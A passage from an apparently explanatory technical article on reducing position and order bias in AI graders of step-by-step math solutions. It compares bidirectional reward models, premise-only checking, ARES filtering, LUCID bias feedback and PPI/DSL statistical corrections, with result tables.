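reverse score: r_t(R) = f(s_t | q, s_T, …, s_{t+1})

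A small network called a gate takes the model's internal state from both streams and outputs a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The final score is

r_t = g_t · r_t(F) + (1 − g_t) · r_t(R).

The gate adds 0.3% to the number of parameters. BiPRM needs almost twice the computation of a forward PRM, but the two streams run in parallel, so scoring takes only about 5% longer.

Both streams' scores matched the labels least well near the middle of the trace, where errors typically begin. The reverse stream had the lower error between 10% and 30% of the way through, and the forward stream had the lower error near 90%. The gate learned this pattern, giving the forward stream more weight as the trace went on.

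Changing the weights of the forward and reverse streams over the trace makes a step's final score depend on its position by design. Suppose a step gets 0.9 from the forward stream and 0.2 from the reverse stream. Its final score is 0.41 if it comes early in the trace, where the forward weight is 0.3, and 0.69 if it comes late, where the forward weight is 0.7. This is reasonable if each stream is more reliable where it gets more weight.

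On ProcessBench, BiPRM raised the average F1 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 24.6 to 30.2. The average covers four problem sets and three training losses, and the gains were uneven. With cross-entropy loss, F1 rose from 13.3 to 32.9 on OlympiadBench but only from 37.7 to 37.9 on MATH.

Averaging the scores of two PRMs might help even if both read in the same direction, so the researchers also tested this with two separately trained PRMs. The table gives accuracy in choosing among 8 to 128 solutions, averaged over the 12 published combinations of dataset, generator and training loss.

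| Scoring method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward stream alone | 46.9% |
| Reverse stream alone | 46.3% |
| Two forward PRMs | 47.7% |
| Two reverse PRMs | 47.7% |
| Forward and reverse, equal weights | 49.8% |
| Forward and reverse, with the gate | 50.9% |

Adding a second forward PRM raises the score by about one point. Replacing that second PRM with a reverse stream adds another two points, and the gate adds one more. BiPRM beat both same-direction pairs in all 12 combinations, so extra computation doesn't explain its whole advantage.

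### Direction or information?

These gains may have little to do with order effects. The reverse stream supplies evidence from later steps, which a forward PRM lacks, and it starts with the step that usually states the final answer. BiPRM was also trained on the Math-Shepherd labels, which depend on whether completions reach the correct answer. A stream that can check the stated answer against the problem therefore has a strong clue to every step's label.

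One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The problem defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15. The solution wrongly guesses the formula aₙ = 2n − 1 in step 2 and then appears to prove it. The forward stream scored all five steps at 0.99 or higher. The reverse stream scored step 2 at 0.29, and the paper attributes this to comparing the final formula directly with the problem. The reverse stream also scored step 3 at only 0.38, although that step correctly checks that the formula gives 1 when n = 1. The training label for step 3 is also negative, so the low score counts as correct.

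The reverse stream also scores each step without the lines it relies on. In another example, a solution loses a factor of 2 in going from πr²/(2πr) = 20 to r²/r = 20. The forward stream gave the faulty line 0.01, but the reverse stream gave it 0.63 because the later lines are consistent with it. The gate brought the combined score down to 0.18.

ProcessBench is a better test, because experts supplied its labels and knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal where the first error is. However, the F1 score also depends on how well a grader recognises solutions without errors, and the final answer helps it recognise them.

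Researchers could use two controls to test whether BiPRM's gain comes from the reversed order or from seeing the final answer early. They could remove the final answer from the reverse stream, or place it straight after the problem in the forward stream. If the forward stream did as well as BiPRM once it had the answer, the reversed order would not be the cause of the gain.

In the closest thing to a test of position, researchers merged, split and inserted steps in ProcessBench solutions. The average F1 score fell by 1.9 points for the forward PRM and 1.6 points for BiPRM. That difference is small, and inserted text can affect a grader for reasons besides position. Reverse reading also needs a finished solution, so it can't guide a search.

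### Showing only the premises

Another approach is to give the grader less to read. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. In the earlier solution for x² + 2x, the premises of step 4 are steps 2 and 3, which supply the two numbers it adds.

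The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the solution up to each step and lists the steps it relies on.
2. The model checks the step's calculations in isolation, then checks whether the step follows from its premises. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passes both checks but relies on a faulty premise, the program marks it as an inherited error.

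This could reduce two kinds of order effect, because the prompt no longer has to get longer as the trace goes on and the grader never reads its own earlier verdicts. Those verdicts still affect later steps, but only through the program's fixed rule, so rejecting one step can't make the grader more likely to reject another that doesn't depend on it.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 607 solutions, using reference labels from OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH. The next table shows how often each grader labeled steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers.

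| Grader and context | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gains are on inherited errors, which the program identifies. The graders also caught more of the other errors, but they rejected more correct steps. If we treat the first two columns as false alarms and hits, d′ falls from about 2.1 to 1.9 for Llama and stays at about 1.7 for GPT-4o. This calculation is rough because the graders also had to name the right kind of error, but it suggests that hiding irrelevant steps made them stricter without making them better at recognising new mistakes.

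The two conditions also used different prompts. The baseline prompt asked for one of several error types in a single answer and told the model to focus only on whether the current step was valid. That instruction could lead the model to accept a valid inference from a false premise, which the benchmark counts as an inherited error. A fairer baseline would use the same separate checks and the same program but show all the earlier steps. Reporting accuracy at each step position would also show whether the method helps late steps most, as it should if long context is the problem.

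The larger models found more than 90% of the premises in most tests, and using the reference premises instead made little difference to accuracy, so finding the premises is not the main difficulty. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the links between statements were often sparse, so a grader needed only a few statements to check a conclusion. *Graph of Verification* (2025) recommends showing only direct premises when reasoning is well structured, as in a formal proof. The alternative it describes is to show everything verified so far.

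Some systems for research mathematics already work this way. The verifier in *Danus* (2026) receives only the submitted text and the facts it cites. One theorem rested on 664 supporting facts in chains up to 54 deep, and across the project's experiments the researchers revoked an accepted fact only once. Under the verifier's instructions in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a step can pass only if every item it uses is confirmed. The agent must also take the most critical unresolved step next, wherever it is in the proof.

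### Leaving out rejected steps

A related method shows the grader only the earlier claims it has accepted. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called ARES. It starts from the facts given in the problem and estimates the probability that they support the first new claim. It then keeps the claim with that probability, moves on to the next one, and repeats the whole process many times. A claim's final score is its average probability over all the runs.

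For a ten-step solution, 265 runs put every score within 0.1 of its true average with 90% confidence. Cutting this to 17 runs hardly changed accuracy on the synthetic tests and lowered the PRMBench score by a few points. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so more runs won't correct the model if it misjudges whether a claim follows.

On synthetic proofs in which every step had to use a stated rule, ARES had an F1 of 90.3, compared with 62.8 for a GPT-4o-mini judge that read the whole chain. ARES stayed at 89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps. In one example, a proof used a rule that didn't exist, then applied a real rule to the result. The whole-chain judge rejected the invented rule but accepted the next step, while ARES rejected both.

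ARES's advantage over the whole-chain judge disappeared on PRMBench. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0 and the judge 64.3. With Qwen3-4B, they scored 63.6 and 67.5. You et al. note that errors spread less in natural datasets and that the labels don't always record when an error has spread.

Filtering can also create a new position pattern. Suppose that each step depends on the one before, and that the model gives a sound step a probability of 0.95 when its premise is present and 0 when it is missing. The score of step k is then

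0.95^k,

which is 0.95 at step 1 and 0.60 at step 10, although every step is sound. A single cut-off would treat the late steps more strictly. In the example with the invented rule, ARES gave two sound steps 0.79 and 0.82, while the same model gave both 1.00 when it saw all the earlier claims. ARES can still do well on long chains if the model is almost certain about each sound step, as it may be with simple synthetic rules.

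### What happens when the context is missing

In a side experiment by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, replacing the earlier steps with labelled examples lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 21.6 points, which shows the risk of removing too much. Restoring the steps recovered 14.9 of those points, and the irrelevant examples seem to account for the other 6.7. Taking examples from the same problem where possible recovered only 0.7 points more.

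The test removed necessary steps along with unnecessary ones, so its result doesn't contradict premise-only checking. On PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was also higher with more context: 59.6 when You and colleagues showed it all the earlier claims and 48.4 when it saw only the facts in the problem. Graders that saw only the problem and one step also did worse in the Hard2Verify tests described earlier. When a program can't identify the premises reliably, including too many earlier steps is safer than leaving out a necessary one.

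### Telling a grader how it is biased

LUCID, a method from Murugaboopathy and colleagues, leaves the solution unchanged and adds a description of the grader's past errors to the prompt. Using a sample of steps labelled by experts, it calculates the grader's signed bias, both overall and for each type of step, and the correlation between a step's position and the grader's error. It adds these findings to the prompt only if the overall bias is larger than two percentage points and more than twice its standard error, calculated with steps grouped by problem. For GPT-5-mini, the message said that the model called 83.1% of steps correct when the true rate was 91.3%, that it was especially strict on computation and verification, and that it under-rated later steps. GPT-5-mini then graded new steps with this message in its prompt. Finally, LUCID checks the grader against new expert labels and removes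 the message if the overall bias hasn't shrunk.

On 1,000 new steps from PRM800K, one round of correction reduced the gap between GPT-5-mini's approval rate and the experts' from 7.8 to 0.9 points and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. The researchers put the cost at about $500 for 1,000 expert labels and $0.30 for the extra model calls.

The checks matter because the same feedback can worsen the scoring of a grader that doesn't need it. When GLM-5.2, whose gap was only 1.4 points, received GPT-5-mini's feedback, its accuracy rose by 3.1 points but its gap widened to 2.3 points. On ProcessBench, feedback raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points on Omni-MATH, where it had been far too strict, but lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points on GSM8K, where it had already been right 94.6% of the time.

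### Why a blind shift loses real errors

GPT-5-mini rejected 162 of the 1,000 steps, but only 84 of the 1,000 were unsound. A developer could make these totals match without regrading by changing 78 randomly chosen rejections to approvals. Of the original rejections, 18 were real errors and 144 were false alarms. Random changes would remove about 48% of each, leaving about nine real errors among the rejections.

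The published results follow this pattern. The table gives counts implied by the published rates.

| Method | Steps rejected | Real errors found, out of 84 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini before feedback | 162 | 18 | 144 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5-mini after feedback | 93 | 17 | 76 | 85.7% |
| Blind shift to match the overall rate | 84 | 7 | 77 | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned to find errors | 160 | 29 | 131 | 81.4% |
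| Approving every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.6% |

Feedback and the blind shift give similar accuracy, but feedback keeps ten more real detections. Matching the random changes to each step's type and position didn't help, because on average these changes kept only about six real detections. Approving every step gives the highest accuracy but detects no errors, so accuracy is a poor guide when nine in ten steps are sound.

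Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested whether feedback helped the grader tell sound steps from unsound ones, using the 84 unsound steps and 84 randomly chosen sound ones. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 57.1% to 58.3%. They conclude that feedback changes how strict the grader is but not how well it distinguishes the two.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks because the sample left little room for improvement. The published scores imply that, before feedback, GPT-5-mini had wrongly rejected only six of the 84 chosen sound steps (7%), compared with 16% of all the sound steps. Over all 1,000 steps, the unweighted average of accuracy on sound and unsound steps rose from 52.9% to 56.0%. GPT-5-mini may have become slightly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, but the evidence is thin because there were only 84 unsound steps. The very small fine-tuned model reached 62.0%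 on the same measure.

A shift works better with PRMs because they output scores instead of just verdicts. Under the earlier model r_t = q_t + b(t), a developer can estimate b(t) as the average difference between scores and expert labels at each position, then subtract it from each score. Steps at the same position keep their ranking. The estimate needs many labels, though. With 100 labels per position and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the differences, its standard error is 0.04, almost as large as the 0.05 change per step in the earlier examples.

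### The bias that remains late in the trace

LUCID's feedback helps more on late steps than on early ones, but it doesn't remove the position effect. It corrected 30% of GPT-5-mini's mistakes in the first fifth of the trace and 65% in the last fifth. In a separate test on steps from the second half of their traces, feedback reduced the gap from 18.4 to 8.5 points, so the grader was still clearly too strict on those steps.

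The researchers also took the feedback apart. Accuracy started at 79.0%, and each version of the message ran four times.

| Feedback | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bias only | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| Bias by type of step only | 84.4% | 5.4 |
| Position trend only | 81.3% | 2.3 |
| All three | 84.1% | 5.1 |

Telling GPT-5-mini that it under-rated later steps helped less than telling it that it was too strict overall. The comparison somewhat favours the overall message, which states the size of the error in percentage points. The position message gives a correlation, and the model can't work out from that how far to adjust.

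In another test, feedback drawn only from the first half of each trace, where the bias was mild, reduced the late-step gap to 8.8 points, almost the same as with feedback from whole traces. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to respond mainly to the general message that it is too strict. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest writing separate feedback for different parts of the trace. A useful test would give the late steps their own approval rates and check that the grader doesn't become too lenient on the early steps.

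### Correcting the statistics instead of the grader

A small expert sample can also correct conclusions about a large collection of AI verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the average error in the sample to the result for the full collection. Write Ŷ for the grader's verdict on a step and Y for the expert's, with 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. For an average approval rate, the formula is

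corrected rate = average of Ŷ over all steps + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the labelled steps.

GPT-5-mini approved 59.9% of steps in the last fifth of their traces. Suppose experts check 100 of these steps and approve 92, while GPT-5-mini approved 60 of the same 100. The correction adds the 32-point difference to 59.9% and gives 91.9%, close to the experts' actual rate of 92.1%. The correction removes any grader bias on average if the steps that experts check are a random sample.

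Design-based supervised learning (DSL) adds a model that predicts the expert's verdict. In LUCID, this model uses the step's type, position, length and difficulty together with the grader's verdict, and it makes each prediction μ̂_i after learning from other problems. DSL then calculates

Ỹ_i = μ̂_i + (b_i / π_i) · (Y_i − μ̂_i),

where b_i is 1 if an expert labelled the step and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance that the step entered the expert sample. The second term corrects the average even when the predictions are poor.

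Ỹ_i makes sense only in averages and regressions, not as a score for a single step. With 1,000 labels for 594,690 steps, each labelled step represents about 595 steps. If the model predicts 0.9 for a labelled step that the expert rejects, Ỹ_i is about −534. To score individual steps, developers use μ̂_i, which can correct for position because position is one of its inputs.

DSL helps most when expert labels are scarce. In a regression of soundness on step features, the average error in the coefficients was 6.09 with 200 expert labels alone and 0.84 with DSL. DSL also beat PPI with 200 labels. With about 1,200 labels, DSL and the expert labels alone did equally well, and with 2,875 the expert labels alone did better.

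The predictions also reduced GPT-5-mini's grading errors late in the trace. After two rounds of refinement, with a cut-off of 0.5, its agreement with experts on steps in the last fifth rose from 58.8% to 75.6%. But approving every one of those steps would give about 92% agreement, so much of this gain could come from accepting more steps without finding more errors.

### What improved the choice of solutions

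The largest practical gain in the LUCID research came from DSL's predictions. Murugaboopathy and colleagues ranked the solutions to 7,348 MATH problems by their average step score. The top solution had the correct final answer for 15.2% of problems when they used GPT-5-mini's original verdicts, and for 28.9% when they used DSL's predicted probabilities. They did not use re-grading with feedback here, because they would have had to re-grade every solution.

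It is also unclear how much of the gain came from correcting bias. The original verdicts are only 0 or 1, so many solutions have the same average, and predicted probabilities break those ties. The probabilities put a correct solution first more often than the experts' own labels, which did so for 27.5% of problems. The researchers give tie-breaking as one reason.

In another experiment, the researchers trained simple PRMs on step features, using either GPT-5-mini's original verdicts or DSL's predictions as labels, so both sets of scores were continuous. The PRMs trained on the original verdicts picked a correct solution for 17.0% of problems, and those trained on DSL's predictions did so for 18.8%, a difference of only 1.8 points. Both are much cruder than a PRM that reads the text, so this result doesn't settle how the 13.7 points divide. Breaking ties at random among the original verdicts,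 or using GPT-5-mini's own probabilities, would give a clearer comparison.

### Instructions and balanced training data

The closest evidence on telling a grader to ignore order is LUCID's position-only message, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points. That message included the direction of the measured bias, whereas an instruction to ignore order doesn't indicate whether the model should be stricter or more lenient. The exact wording probably matters less, since detailed, concise and minimal versions of LUCID's feedback gave similar accuracies (86.2%, 85.6% and 85.7%). Research on people also gives little reason to rely on general advice, since recency effects persisted among participants who had trained to understand the task.

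Weighting the rarer label more heavily at each position in the training data, so that both labels count equally, could remove one source of the bias. If 90% of the labels at step 1 are positive, a negative label there would have nine times the weight of a positive one. Position alone would then not help a PRM predict the label, and a completely unclear step would score about 0.5 anywhere. But the scores would no longer be probabilities, because late steps may really fail more often.

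PRISM comes close to this by comparing steps at the same position, but its tests don't show whether its position bias changed. Balanced data may also not be enough, since the small networks that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained on balanced positions still favoured early items. Their task was retrieval, however, so a PRM might respond differently to balanced labels.

### Which human remedies transfer

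Some remedies for human order effects work unchanged on AI graders because they change the order in which material is graded. Others depend on fatigue, memory or training, which differ between models and people.

| Remedy for people | Does it transfer to AI graders? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise or counterbalance separate items | Intact, for whole answers and score options | Averaging over ten orders clearly improved agreement with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. |
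| Shuffle the parts of one item | Not for most derivations | Only two of 120 orders were valid in the five-step example for x² + 2x. |
| Add a marker who works in the opposite order | Altered: a second stream reads the same solution backwards | In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, mixed directions averaged 50.9% in answer selection, against 47.7% for two PRMs reading the same way. Access to the final answer may explain part of this. |
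| Hide earlier marks | Altered: the grader still needs the earlier steps, and a program can pass errors on | GPT-4o's accuracy on inherited errors rose from 13.2% to 44.9% in the test by Mukherjee and colleagues, but the prompts also differed. |
| Adjust marks against an expert sample | Intact for averages, altered for single steps | PPI and DSL correct averages if the sample is random. Blind changes to single verdicts lost more than half of the real detections. |
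| Tell markers how they are biased | Altered: the message needs a measured direction and size | Murugaboopathy and colleagues reduced the overall gap from 7.8 to 0.9 points, but late steps kept a gap of 8.5. |
| Wait until the end before judging | Unreliable | Cekinmez and colleagues found that judgment timing often affected models and people differently. |
| Take breaks or mark smaller batches | Breaks do not; smaller batches do in altered form | A model doesn't tire. A fresh prompt for each solution removes the influence of earlier ones, which a break can't guarantee for a person. |
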